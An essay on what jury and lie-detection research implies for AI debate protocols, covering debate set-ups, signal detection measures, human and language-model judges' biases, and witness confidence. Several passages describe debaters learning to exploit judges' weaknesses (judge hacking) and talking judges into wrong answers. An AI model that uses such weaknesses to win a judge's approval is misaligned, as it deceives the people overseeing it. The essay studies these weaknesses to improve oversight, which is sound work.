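# What jury research on detecting deceptive testimony implies for AI debate protocols

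## Trials, AI debates and how to compare them

AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot fully check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading protocol for scalable oversight, even though it proposes a rival method.

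AI debate yields wrong answers if a skilled debater can talk the judge into them, and training on the results yields AI systems that are good at talking people into things. Jurors are in a similar position to the judge. They hear two sides argue about events they did not see, often with testimony from experts in subjects they have never studied. Psychologists and legal scholars have measured for decades how jurors decide, and some of their findings should apply to AI debate.

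### How a debate protocol works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic procedure as a game:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
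5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. It deliberately covers very little of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. Each side picks its strongest line of argument, so if the best attack on Bali fails, the judge has some reason to think the weaker ones would fail too.

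All of this rests on the premise that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues give the example of a debater who lies about how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The debater must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts has to be false. The opponent picks out a false count, and the debaters keep halving that part of the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If lies can generally be narrowed down in this way, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues rightly treat the premise as something to test in each setting, since few real disputes divide as neatly as a range of numbers.

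The verdict also serves as a training reward. Copies of a model debate one another repeatedly, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour won. People are too slow to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Any systematic mistake in the judging therefore passes into the trained system, and debaters may learn to win by exploiting it, which is known as judge hacking. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an early example of such training with language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate mainly as a way of labelling rewards, in which a weak judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer.

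In the original game, Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and even agree, so neither has to lie. To test whether honesty wins, experimenters usually assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. They also need debaters who know more than the judge, and the simplest way to arrange this is to hide information from the judge.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid a short story. Their debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could read all of it. The judge saw only a hard comprehension question and two possible answers, and began by giving a probability for each. In 91% of debates that first estimate lay between 45% and 55%, so the judges really were starting from ignorance. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, and afterwards took turns. Each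 turn allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be verbatim quotations that the software marked as genuine. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could expose less than 2% of the text. After every round the judge revised the probabilities and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t the number of times the judge chose to go on. Leaving the penalty aside, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scored −0.15, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.32. Under this rule judges do best, on average, by reporting what they actually believe.

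Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy to find out what the second debater contributes. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, which is correct half the time by design. The judge can question the consultant, who gets twice the space per turn so that the judge reads as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model will learn to produce outputs that sound right, even when they are false.

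Hiding a document from the judge creates information asymmetry, which is only a stand-in for the real problem. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* objects that most of the encouraging results for debate come from set-ups with this kind of artificial barrier between judge and answer. A judge who has not seen a story could still follow any argument about it, but may be lost in a specialist's reasoning even with every page available. Jurors encounter both missing information and reasoning they can't follow.

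### The jury as lie detector

In US criminal trials, the jury decides whom to believe. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Scheffer* (1998) contains a blunt statement of this doctrine. Edward Scheffer, an airman working as a drug informant, had tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, he wanted to introduce a polygraph test in which, according to the examiner, he showed no deception when he denied using drugs. Military rules forbid such evidence, and the Court upheld the ban. Justice Thomas, quoting a 1973 appeals ruling, wrote that a fundamental premise of the criminal trial is that "the jury is the lie detector." To support the view that jurors are fit for this role, he cited an 1891 decision that credited them with "natural intelligence" and "practical knowledge of men and the ways of men."

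Only three other justices joined that part of Thomas's opinion. Justice Kennedy, writing for himself and three others, thought it "overreaches" to argue that polygraph evidence would diminish the jury's role. He objected to the idea that jurors need shielding from a polygrapher's opinion, but did not dispute their responsibility for judging credibility. Thomas cited precedent for the jurors' competence but no measurement of it. That competence matters a great deal because, according to a FindLaw commentary, appeals courts defer strongly to a jury's choice to believe one witness over another.

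In *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit*, Rakoff describes cross-examination as the adversarial system's way of exposing lies, through tough questioning that tests whether a witness's story is consistent and credible. AI debate has a similar premise, since both rely on an opponent to find the weak point and on a lay listener to recognise it. Irving and colleagues observed that legal argument includes experts explaining details to judges and juries with no knowledge of the field, and wrote that a better understanding of when such argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates.

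### What a mock-jury experiment can measure

Real verdicts are poorly suited to that kind of study. Usually nobody has an independent record of what happened, and where one exists the case may never come to trial. Exonerations reveal some wrongful convictions, but only in cases that somebody reinvestigated, and they reveal almost nothing about wrongful acquittals. Researchers can ask the trial judge for a private opinion, but that only measures whether judge and jury agree, and both may be wrong. Legal scholars call a trial's ability to separate the guilty from the innocent its "diagnosticity", and Simon (2011) is a law review article on how limited it is.

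In a mock-jury experiment, researchers write or film a short case, recruit participants, and give different groups versions that differ in one detail. For example, the expert may sound confident in one version and hesitant in the other, or the trial judge may give a warning in only one. Participants return a verdict, alone or after deliberating, and often rate the witnesses. Researchers assign the versions at random, so with enough participants, a clear difference in verdicts suggests that the altered detail caused it.

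That establishes what moves jurors. To test whether it moves them towards the truth, the experimenter needs a ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Lie-detection researchers get one by telling some people to lie and others to be honest, then showing the recordings to judges. Mock-jury researchers more often vary the quality of the evidence, for example by giving the expert's study a proper control group in one version and none in the other. This ground truth is weaker, because it settles which testimony deserves more weight but not what the verdict should have been.

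Debate experiments also need questions with known true answers. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list this requirement first, even though debate is eventually meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. This kind of control makes experiments less realistic. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, reviewed attempts to detect memories with brain scans, which also work only if the test's designer already knows something about what happened. They question how far results from memories created in the laboratory, even those of a mock crime, apply to real ones. The same doubt may apply to studies of volunteers who lie on instruction with nothing at stake.

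### Telling accuracy from suspicion

Suppose a warning about dishonest experts leads mock jurors to reject more bad testimony. They may have become better at spotting it, or they may be rejecting more testimony of every kind. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities by measuring discrimination separately from response bias. Discrimination is how well a judge separates true statements from false ones. Response bias is the judge's general leaning towards answering "true" or "false".

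To measure them, call it a hit when the judge labels a false statement false, and a false alarm when the judge labels a true statement false. Discrimination is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge who calls lies and truths false equally often has a d′ of zero. The usual measure of response bias, c, is minus half the sum of the z values for the proportion of lies called false and the proportion of truths called false. A positive c means the judge leans towards answering "true", which deception researchers call truth bias, and a negative c means the judge leans towards "false".

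In this invented example a judge hears 100 false and 100 true statements:

| Judge | False statements called false | True statements called false | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 20 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| After a warning | 80 | 60 | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After useful training instead | 50 | 14 | 68% | 1.08 | 0.54 |

The warning doubles the number of lies the judge catches, but it also triples the number of honest statements the judge rejects, and overall accuracy stays the same. In an experiment with only false statements, the warning would have looked like a large improvement. Outside the laboratory, it could do harm. If nine statements in ten were true, the same judge's accuracy would fall from 76% to 44%. The judge catches fewer lies with the useful training than with the warning, but the training is the only change in the table that improves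 discrimination between true and false statements. Jury researchers call a change like the warning a scepticism effect, because jurors come to doubt strong and weak evidence alike. A sensitivity effect helps them tell the two apart. Overall accuracy, such as the 54% typical of lie-detection experiments, cannot by itself show how strongly a judge tends towards belief or disbelief.

Response bias works differently in debate and in consultancy. A judge who hears a single consultant, like a juror who hears a single witness, can be too trusting or too suspicious. When there are two debaters and one of them must be right, equal suspicion of both cancels out, but the judge can still favour the first speaker or the answer they already believed.

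Judges can also do better in debates than in consultancies simply because they have two pieces of evidence to draw on, so a gap between the formats is not automatically evidence that arguing exposes lies. In the standard version of the theory, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time about single statements and 76% of the time when choosing which of two statements is true. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates, and the same formula would turn 74% into about 82% without any rebuttal. This comparison is rough, since it treats the two debaters' cases as independent evidence and ignores the consultant's extra space.

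### Who asked for human evidence

Irving and Askell made the early case for bringing psychologists into this work. They argued that debate would help a judge reach better answers than the judge could alone, provided the judge could follow an argument and give up a bias once somebody pointed it out. They also argued that a judge below some threshold of ability would reward convincing errors, which the debaters would then learn to supply. Nobody knew whether ordinary people were above that threshold. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be identified, whether their skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training or teamwork helps.

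Language models of the time could not debate in ordinary language, so researchers proposed experiments with human debaters. In one informal trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson sided with the lying debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. Today's models can debate well, so human debaters are largely no longer needed, but the questions about human judges remain.

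The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since turned them into a research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, as part of The Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million. The agenda addresses systematic human error that enters AI training through people's ratings. Its proposed studies include ones on weighting judges by their confidence, pooling their answers and giving them more time. The institute also wants human trials of protocols that so far exist mainly as theory. One is prover-estimator debate, a response to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

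In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, yet their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". Of the five bottlenecks they name, the closest to a juror's problem is that supervisors' expertise limits what they can verify. In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that psychologists have for decades documented systematic distortions in how people evaluate options, but that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text.

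Theorists have reached a similar point. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) contains a new protocol and a proof that it is, in a precise sense, the best possible without further assumptions about the structure of the human judgements that decide debates. Which assumptions are safe depends partly on how people judge. Experiments with human judges have begun to appear, though they are still few compared with the courtroom literature. In one of them, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it.

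### Three questions for every courtroom finding

*Does the debate judge have the same cue?* Jurors watch faces, hear voices and notice pauses. Debate judges mostly read text, and experimenters try to remove other cues that might give a liar away. Michael and colleagues released both debaters' speeches at the same time because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people argue about a picture the judge cannot see. The judge can spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to list details. A human liar struggles to invent details that fast, but an AI system may not. Findings about nerves and hesitation therefore mostly don't apply to debates between AI systems. Findings about confident wording are more likely to apply, because text conveys confidence too.

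Jurors and debate judges have different tasks. A criminal juror decides whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and may acquit while believing neither side. This standard is meant to favor acquittal. A judge in a debate between two assigned answers has to pick one of them, so a similar leaning would have no use. Debate judges may also be able to question the speakers after every round or rely on quotations that software has verified. In most lie-detection experiments, participants judge a single statement that nobody contradicts, which is closer to consultancy than to debate.

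Witnesses, laboratory volunteers, lawyers and AI debaters have different incentives. A lying witness usually has something personal to protect, risks a perjury charge and gets one attempt. A volunteer in a laboratory lies because a researcher said to. Lawyers are more like AI debaters, since they argue for an assigned side and improve with practice, but even a whole career gives them few verdicts to learn from compared with a model in training. A debater can go through a vast number of training debates before the same judge, or a model of that judge, and training adjusts it after each verdict towards whatever the judge rewards. If the judge has a weakness that witnesses occasionally exploit by accident, debaters could learn to exploit it every time.

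## How well people tell lies from truth

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, at least in the experiments psychologists have run since the 1940s. The speakers are usually volunteers talking about their opinions or something they have just seen, and the judges have never met them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 speakers, who each talked for a little under a minute, and half of the statements were lies.

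Participants were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%, and no group scored above 73%. People whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, trial judges and psychiatrists, did no better than other people who judged the same recordings.

Since the judges called 39% of the truths false, their discrimination was

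d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

and their response bias, c, was 0.18, a mild truth bias. When Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group, the average was 0.24. Even the untrained judge in the invented example earlier, with a d′ of 0.59, was far better than this.

Groups differed more in how suspicious they were than in how well they told lies from truths. Those that caught more of the lies also tended to reject more of the truths, and a group's overall accuracy was unrelated to the share of statements it believed. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) cites a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, from 2008, as finding that individuals also barely differ in their ability to detect deceit. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether good judges can be identified, but for this kind of task there may be hardly any to find. Bond and DePaulo attribute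 the occasional score of 70% to luck.

Judges can't tell when they are right, either. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy across 18 samples, which is not distinguishable from zero. Confidence was, however, associated with a tendency to believe people. This is a problem for the UK AI Security Institute's idea of weighting judges by their confidence, since in these studies the weights would mostly favour judges who tend to believe people. A debate judge who has just read a verified quotation may have better grounds for confidence, though.

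### Belief as the default

The leading explanation of the truth bias is communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that they usually don't even consider the possibility of a lie. He regards this as a sensible habit, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. The idea began with an early experiment in which he and a colleague made judges suspicious and found that they still leaned towards belief.

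Bond and DePaulo argue that people picture liars as anxious and ashamed. Most liars don't fit this picture because they have already justified the lie to themselves and don't feel that way. People are also reluctant to call a statement a lie because that amounts to calling the speaker a liar. Both explanations suggest that laboratory studies understate everyday trust, since experimenters make judges consider whether someone is being honest, which they would rarely do on their own.

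*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of truth-default theory. The veracity effect is the gap between people's accuracy on truths and their accuracy on lies. Because of this gap, a judge's overall accuracy depends on the proportion of statements that are lies. The reanalysis examines the consequences of the field's habit of using equal numbers of lies and truths, which 343 of the 384 groups in Bond and DePaulo's collection judged.

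Outside the laboratory the mix is usually different. Suppose that a judge with the average rates hears 1,000 statements, of which 10% are lies:

| | Judge calls it false | Judge calls it true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 47 | 53 |
| 900 truths | 351 | 549 |

The judge is right 596 times, or about 60%, which is better than the laboratory average without any improvement in skill. But only 47 of the judge's 398 accusations, about 12%, are correct. Since 10% of all the statements are lies, an accusation adds almost no information. Someone who believed every statement would have been right 90% of the time. The example assumes that the judge's rates stay the same when lies become rare, but a judge who knew they were rare would presumably accuse fewer people.

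Experimental debates and consultancies avoid this problem because their designers set the share of wrong answers at half. The problem returns when a person checks a single AI system that is usually right, because most of the answers that a reviewer with these rates flagged would be correct.

### Why judges fail

There are two obvious explanations for such poor results. Judges may be looking for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, in which case somebody could teach them better ones. Or liars may behave so much like honest people that there is little to see. Hartwig and Bond set out to decide between these using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for judgements that people make from uncertain cues. A cue here is anything observable about the speaker or the statement, such as the amount of detail. The model splits accuracy into three factors:

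r = R₁ × R₂ × G

Here r is the correlation between actual lying and judged lying. R₁ is how well a set of cues predicts who is lying, and R₂ is how well the same cues predict whom the judges call a liar. G is the correlation between those two predictions. If G were 1, judges would give the cues the same relative weight as a statistician predicting actual lies.

Hartwig and Bond estimated R₁ at 0.36 from 59 samples of speakers and R₂ at 0.63 from 30 samples. They took the accuracy correlation, 0.21, from Bond and DePaulo's results and worked out G from the rest:

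0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

By this estimate, judges already use roughly the right cues, and choosing them perfectly would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Accuracy is limited mainly by R₁, which measures how well the cues predict whether someone is lying. In lens-model studies of other topics, cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lies that well and nothing else changed, accuracy would more than double, to 0.47.

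Hartwig and Bond inferred G instead of measuring it, which required assuming that the errors in the two predictions were unrelated. If those errors were slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, G would be between 0.73 and 0.86. That would leave judges more room to improve, but not much. With G at 0.73, the fuller version of the formula gives an accuracy of about 0.27 for a judge who weighted the cues perfectly.

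A direct comparison of 57 cues also counts against the idea that judges look for the wrong things. The cues that went with actual lying tended to be the ones that made people look like liars. But judges read too much into them, as the average cue had a correlation of 0.09 with lying and 0.25 with being called a liar. Apparent competence is an extreme case. People who seemed competent were much more likely to be believed (a correlation of −0.59 with judged lying), yet seeming competent had almost no relation to actual lying (−0.02, from three small samples). An AI debater will probably seem competent whichever side it argues.

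*Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that many signs of lying may be much weaker than published results suggest, because of publication bias and small studies.

Hartwig and Bond conclude that it is easier to improve lie detection by increasing the differences in how liars and truth-tellers behave than by teaching judges what to look for. This is encouraging for debate, which also tries to increase those differences. A liar with an opponent has to answer objections, and each answer is another chance to say something that can be shown to be false. Some styles of questioning work the same way.

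### Demeanour in court and in debate

Courts nevertheless encourage people to watch the witness. Bond and DePaulo quote model instructions that ask American jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". Denault (2020), in *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception*, describes a British Columbia trial judge who in 2019 gave little weight to a man's testimony, partly because he saw him "cough, fidget, scratch his neck". Research has found that none of these behaviours is a valid sign of lying. Because appeal courts seldom review such assessments, a trial judge who misreads people may go a whole career without finding out.

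People may rely on demeanour less than they say they do. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey that asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, and avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51 of them. But when people actually judged whether someone was lying, eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with being called a liar, weaker than most of the cues in the meta-analysis.

Debate judges usually read text, and there is good evidence that this makes them little worse at detecting lies. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, against 53% for sound alone and 54% for sound and video together. In experiments that compared formats directly, judges did better with a transcript than with silent video, and about as well as with sound, with or without video. Readers also trusted the speakers less than viewers did, though this finding comes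 from only five comparisons. In a trial, hiding the witness's face removes a source of error that a debate between AI systems does not have.

### Are laboratory lies too trivial?

Bond and DePaulo found that lies were at most slightly easier to detect when speakers were motivated to be believed. Critics have long objected that volunteers in these experiments have nothing to lose, and that a defendant lying to stay out of prison might give more away. In experiments that varied speakers' motivation, the lies of motivated speakers were slightly easier to detect, but the difference disappeared when Bond and DePaulo compared whole studies with and without such motivation. Motivated speakers looked less honest whether they were lying or telling the truth. Researchers have also tested people on murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies in criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report that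 accuracy stays within a few points of 50%.

That is a good answer to the complaint about stakes, but Bond and DePaulo's own reservation about the research is more important. Their judges had to decide on the spot, from the statement alone. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour. They mention physical evidence or what somebody else told them, which they often learned days or months after the lie. The 54% figure therefore measures how well people read a speaker and shows little about how well they weigh evidence.

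### Witnesses with a known motive to lie

Unlike the people who judge statements in most laboratory studies, jurors sometimes know exactly why a speaker might lie. The best-studied case is the jailhouse informant, a prisoner who testifies, often in return for a lighter sentence, that another prisoner confessed to him. Psychologists call this kind of testimony a secondary confession.

Jurors ought to be wary of informants who are offered a reward. The University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information* describes an experiment by Jessica Swanner and Denise Beike, who had expected incentives to bring forward more true secondary confessions. Beike said that an incentive instead brought forward "not the reluctant informant, but the opportunistic."

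Mock jurors often fail to account for signs that an informant may be unreliable. Neuschatz and colleagues reported two experiments in *Secondary confessions expert testimony and unreliable testimony*. Participants who heard about a secondary confession were significantly more likely to vote guilty than those who did not. The informant's incentive and the number of earlier cases in which he had testified as an informant (none, five or twenty) made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, some participants heard an expert explain why such witnesses are unreliable, but this did not change the share of guilty verdicts.

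One explanation is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Jurors making this error would assume that the informant came forward because he is a decent person. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants in *Do Judicial Instructions Aid in Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Jailhouse Informants?* rated an unreliable informant as less trustworthy and less honest than a reliable one, and still gave much the same verdicts.

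At least one later experiment, however, with members of the public eligible for jury service, found that an incentive did affect verdicts, although the size of the incentive had no direct effect. An experiment that finds no difference also doesn't prove that there is none. Still, jurors often seem to discount a paid witness less than they should.

This weakness should matter more in consultancy than in debate. Both debaters have the same motive to win, so a judge who ignores motive loses no information about which of them is wrong. A consultant has the same motive to persuade but no opponent, so the judge has to remember to discount what it says. The informant studies suggest that knowing about a motive is not enough to make people do this.

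### Choosing between two speakers

A judge who knows that one of two speakers is wrong can't believe both, and has to compare them. To see how much this helps, suppose that each speaker makes some impression of dishonesty on the judge. The impressions vary from speaker to speaker along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average liar scores d′ higher than the average truth-teller. The judge accuses whoever seems more dishonest. The difference between the two impressions then has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of accusing the right speaker is

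P = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. For a single statement, an unbiased judge who hears equal numbers of lies and truths is right with probability Φ(d′/2).

| d′ | One statement, unbiased judge | Two contradictory speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (from the 47% and 61% rates) | 54% | 56% |
| 0.24 (Bond and DePaulo's average) | 55% | 57% |
| 0.40 | 58% | 61% |

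So comparing the two speakers raises the accuracy of a judge with ordinary human skill by about two percentage points. The formula assumes that impressions of liars and truth-tellers vary equally and that the judge's impressions of the two speakers are independent. Independence is doubtful, since both speakers are talking about the same subject to the same judge. If a strange topic makes both sound dishonest, comparing them cancels out that effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two impressions, accuracy would be 58% instead of 56%. A liar who imitates the honest speaker's manner, however, would reduce d′ itself.

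Bond and DePaulo also report "a mean accuracy d of roughly .40", which is in the last row of the table because it is easily mistaken for d′. To calculate d, they divided the average gap between how honest truths and lies seemed by a standard deviation that usually reflects how much judges differ from one another. The divisor for d′ is how much single impressions vary. When each judge classifies several statements, averaging removes much of the noise, so judges' averages vary less than single impressions do, and dividing by this smaller spread makes d larger. A longer test would therefore tend to increase d even if nobody had become better at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo use d to compare lie detection with other findings in social psychology, where it ranks above the middle. The formula for two speakers should not use d. The accuracy correlation of 0.21 in the lens model is d in another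 form.

Real debate judges do far better than 56%: Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of debates. To reach that by comparing impressions alone, they would have needed a d′ of about 1.4, seven times the human average for lie detection. The quotations and rebuttals presumably account for most of the difference. Judges would be right roughly 56% of the time if the debaters' arguments gave them nothing to check.

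Judges may also keep the habit of believing people during a debate. The judge has to reject one of the two answers but can still accept every supporting claim that nobody challenges. With only 750 characters a turn, an honest debater may have to leave some false claims unchallenged.

### AI models as lie detectors

Weaker AI models often serve as judges in debates, so their record as lie detectors matters too. Programs trained for the task do better than unaided people. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 text classifiers, most of which learn from statements already labelled true or false. Average accuracy was 74.4% on an even mix of lies and truths. Large language models did no better than older statistical methods. People who score transcripts with a systematic checklist reach about 70%.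 Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy is limited to 70–75% under the field's current research methods.

These figures may overstate the classifiers' accuracy. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and classifiers were less accurate on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Rare lies are a problem for programs too. When 90% of the examples were of one kind, the predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would get by always giving the more common answer. A debate judge would also rarely have labelled examples of those debaters' lies to learn from.

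General-purpose models without such training have been much more erratic. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old Google model, judged recordings of people. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends, and it showed a strong truth bias there, believing 71.7% of the statements. When it judged interrogations about cheating, the bias reversed and it called more than three-quarters of the people liars. Levine says he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data on people.

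In *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a university news report on the research, Higley (2025) writes that in one study the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. These rates give a d′ of 0.21, almost exactly the human figure, and a c of −0.97, compared with 0.18 for people. In that study, the model discriminated about as well as people typically do and differed from them almost entirely in its bias. Such a bias can sharply reduce accuracy when most people are honest. On a set of interviews that human judges get right more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% once the share of liars was realistic.

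The bias also varies between models and with the wording of the question. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight language models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, DeepSeek's R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful and the same company's V3 called 60% truthful, though their accuracy was nearly identical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% truthful under the neutral wording, but only about 34% on average under two other wordings that mentioned deception. OpenAI's o3 did best, correctly judging 74% of the truthful reviews and 75% of the fake ones when the prompt raised the possibility of deception. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the particular numbers are less useful than the finding that a prompt's wording can change the bias.

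A debate format would suit a model like R1. It scored only 52.5% when judging reviews one at a time because it labeled nearly all of them genuine. It caught 10 of the 100 fakes and wrongly rejected 5 of the 100 genuine reviews. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.36, and by the formula for two speakers, R1 would be right about 60% of the time if it had to choose which of two reviews was fake. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 15 reviews that R1 called deceptive.

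## How confidence, fluency and style sway a verdict

Listeners tend to believe people who seem competent, even though seeming competent has almost nothing to do with telling the truth. They also tend to believe confident people, but confidence is harder to dismiss because in some circumstances it does indicate accuracy. This effect of confidence matters for debate because an AI debater can write confidently about anything.

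### Confidence in the witness box

Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod, Hedy Dexter and colleagues ran the classic mock-jury experiments on confidence, which Penrod and Cutler (1989) describe in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*. Participants watched a 45-minute videotaped trial of a man accused of robbing a liquor store. The main evidence against him was that the clerk had picked him out of a police lineup. The researchers varied ten details of the case. For example, the robber wore either a cap that hid his hair or no hat, the lineup took place either two or fourteen days after the robbery, and the other people in it either resembled the robber or were whoever happened to be available. The clerk also said she was either 80% or 100% confident that she had picked the right man.

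Among 321 students and 129 experienced jurors, only the clerk's confidence had a significant effect on verdicts. When she was completely confident, 51% of participants convicted, compared with 37% when she was 80% confident. The witnessing conditions had no significant effect, even though participants recalled them with over 90% accuracy and both lawyers had emphasised them in their closing arguments. The experienced jurors also thought the identification more likely to be correct when the robber had pointed a gun at the clerk than when he had kept it hidden, although a visible weapon tends to make witnesses worse at remembering a face.

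Perhaps jurors assumed that the clerk had already allowed for the bad conditions when she said how confident she was. To test this, the researchers asked jurors how likely an average person would be to identify the robber correctly in the same circumstances. Jurors who understood the conditions should have given lower estimates when the robber wore a disguise or the lineup was unfair, but none of the ten details made a significant difference to their estimates.

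Jurors were right to give confidence some weight, since 35 earlier tests had found an average correlation of 0.25 between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy, but they were wrong to give the other details almost none. The same could happen in debate experiments that check whether judges have understood what they read, because a judge can pass that check and still base the decision on something else.

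### When confidence is informative

Later research has made confidence look more useful. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that a witness's confidence is a very good guide to accuracy if the police record it at the first identification and run the lineup properly. They call these conditions "pristine":

- The lineup contains one suspect, and everyone else in it is a "filler" whom the police know to be innocent.
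- The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect.
- The witness says how confident they are straight away.

Wixted and Wells pooled 15 experiments designed to meet such conditions. For each level of confidence they calculated

accuracy = guilty suspects identified / (guilty suspects identified + innocent suspects identified)

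Witnesses who were 0–20% confident were right 63.7% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 97.1% of the time. In these experiments, the culprit is usually present in half of the lineups, so random choices would be right 50% of the time. Real lineups may contain the culprit less often. If only a quarter did, the least confident witnesses would be right about 37% of the time and the most confident about 92%.

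These results are compatible with the low correlations in older research. In three older experiments that Wixted and Wells reanalysed, the average correlation was only 0.37, yet accuracy rose from 61% at the lowest level of confidence to 97% at the highest. A correlation depends partly on how much witnesses' confidence varies, whereas a court wants to know how often a witness at a given level of confidence is right.

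Jurors, however, usually hear about a witness's confidence long after the identification, when other people may have influenced it. A comment such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation and makes them misremember how sure they were originally. Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim, hesitated over a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy." After encouraging feedback from the police she became certain, and at the 1985 trial she confidently identified Ronald Cotton. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

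Unfair lineups also make confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy. In one experiment, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right every time with a fair lineup but only 80% of the time with a biased one. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in a commentary, agree that the first statement of confidence is likely to be more informative than later ones. They caution that pristine conditions are enough to make confidence informative but may not be necessary.

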